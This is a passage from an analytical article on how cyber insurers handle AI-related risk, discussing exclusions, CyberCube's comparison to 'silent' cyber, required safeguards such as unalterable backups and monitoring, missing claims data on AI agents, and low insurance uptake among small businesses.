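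The Binance theft shows how badly a broad exclusion would work. A company in the same position could lose its cover because one of the attackers' four steps went through an AI tool, even though it might have lost the money without that tool. The exclusion would also treat a company that had carefully restricted its agents no better than one that had given them access to everything. It would give both companies a reason to use less AI but no guidance on which safeguards to install.

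The risk analysis company CyberCube expects insurers to repeat with AI what happened with "silent" cyber risk. Older property and liability policies neither included nor excluded damage from computer attacks, and insurers took about a decade to settle which policy should pay for what. CyberCube predicts that insurers will again reach different answers. This fits the growing-pains view, but a decade is slow when new AI models are released every few months.

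Insurance conditions that require specific safeguards have the best record, at least against ordinary attacks. Insurers can ask for backups that attackers can't alter, and the share of Resilience's customers with such backups rose from 79.9% to 85.2% in a year. A record 86% of Coalition's customers hit by ransomware refused to pay in 2025, and refusing is much easier for a company that can restore its own files. The average cost of claims at Allianz fell by more than half in the first half of 2025. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025) credits larger companies' investment in detecting and stopping attacks early. Insurers may have encouraged some of this, but large companies had their own reasons to invest, and none of these figures separates the insurers' influence from those reasons.

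At-Bay's evidence for one such safeguard, round-the-clock professional monitoring, is weaker than it sounds. Every victim of the ransomware group Akira that avoided having its files encrypted had this monitoring. Monitoring may therefore be necessary, but to show how well it works, At-Bay would also have to report how many monitored companies had their files encrypted anyway.

Insurers don't yet have even this much for AI agents. To offer a discount for restricting an agent's permissions, an insurer would need to know how much such restrictions reduce losses, which requires claims records showing whether an agent was involved and what it was allowed to do. Allianz is only now building a system to track the causes of AI losses. Tokio Marine may limit payouts or tighten its terms for customers it considers risky, and from December Sompo will offer a service that scans customers' systems for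 weaknesses visible from the internet. Such a scan could find an outdated PHP server, but probably not an internal AI tool with too much access, like the one the attackers used at Binance.

Small companies will feel this pressure least. In a 2025 survey by Japan's insurance association, only 8.8% of owners of small and medium-sized businesses said they had cyber insurance. At-Bay's customers with revenue below $25 million had 21% more ransomware claims in 2025 than in 2024, and their average ransomware loss rose 40% to $422,000.
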